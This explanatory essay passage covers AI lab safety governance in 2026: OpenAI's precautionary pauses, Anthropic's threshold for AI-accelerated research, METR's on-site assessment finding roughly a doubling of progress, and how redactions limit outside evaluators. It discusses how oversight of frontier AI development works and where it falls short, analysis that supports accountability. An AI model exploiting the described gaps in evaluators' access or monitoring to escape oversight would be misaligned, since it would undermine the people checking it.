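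"Cannot rule out" was a sensible trigger because it made OpenAI act on uncertain evidence. Requiring proof would have let work continue until the tests were conclusive. The pause on 7 August covered only work that did not meet the new controls, so it also gave teams a reason to adopt them.

The longer pauses began only after the events that prompted them. The August pause covered reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) for models that OpenAI was preparing to release. Two weeks is an eighth of a four-month doubling time, and 11 days is less than a tenth. Engineers can repair a network in that time, but such short pauses add almost no warning time for a slow safeguard. Development soon resumed, and by late November OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*.

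### A threshold judged not crossed

Anthropic was watching its own threshold for AI research, which a model reaches if AI roughly doubles the pace of progress. In its August 2026 risk report, the company judged that its models had not reached this threshold. By then, Luisa Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company planned to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development.

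Anthropic invited METR to check the claim. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, where they interviewed staff and had access to the scores of unreleased models and data on training. They estimated that by October, Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own capability index gave 1.9 times, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

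Assessments of these numbers differ on whether the threshold has been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) and thinks the threshold for dramatic acceleration has been crossed. Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

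The threshold is a doubling, and plausible estimates range from well below two to well above it, so the evidence doesn't show whether the threshold has been crossed. METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, where models improve fastest, while Anthropic's threshold concerns overall capabilities. Under the rule OpenAI applied to Astra in August, Anthropic would have had to act as though the threshold had been crossed, because nobody could show that it hadn't been.

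Few people foresaw the acceleration in AI R&D. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial effect. This was partly because outsiders usually test only public models. Anthropic had finished training three stronger models between July and October without releasing them. Including the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

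If progress is twice as fast, warning times calculated at the old pace are twice as long as they should be. An eight-month warning becomes four months, and if the elicitation gap takes up half of that, two months remain. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data.

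Other researchers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the danger. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

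McCandlish's argument justifies keeping the details from competitors. It is a weaker reason to keep them from a regulator bound to secrecy, who could check METR's conclusions without publishing the evidence. Outside evaluators currently see what companies choose to show them, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier and lighter review, was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but did not, and redacted nothing. Still, an evaluator that needs a company's permission to see the evidence, and sometimes to publish, can give warning only as long as the company allows it.
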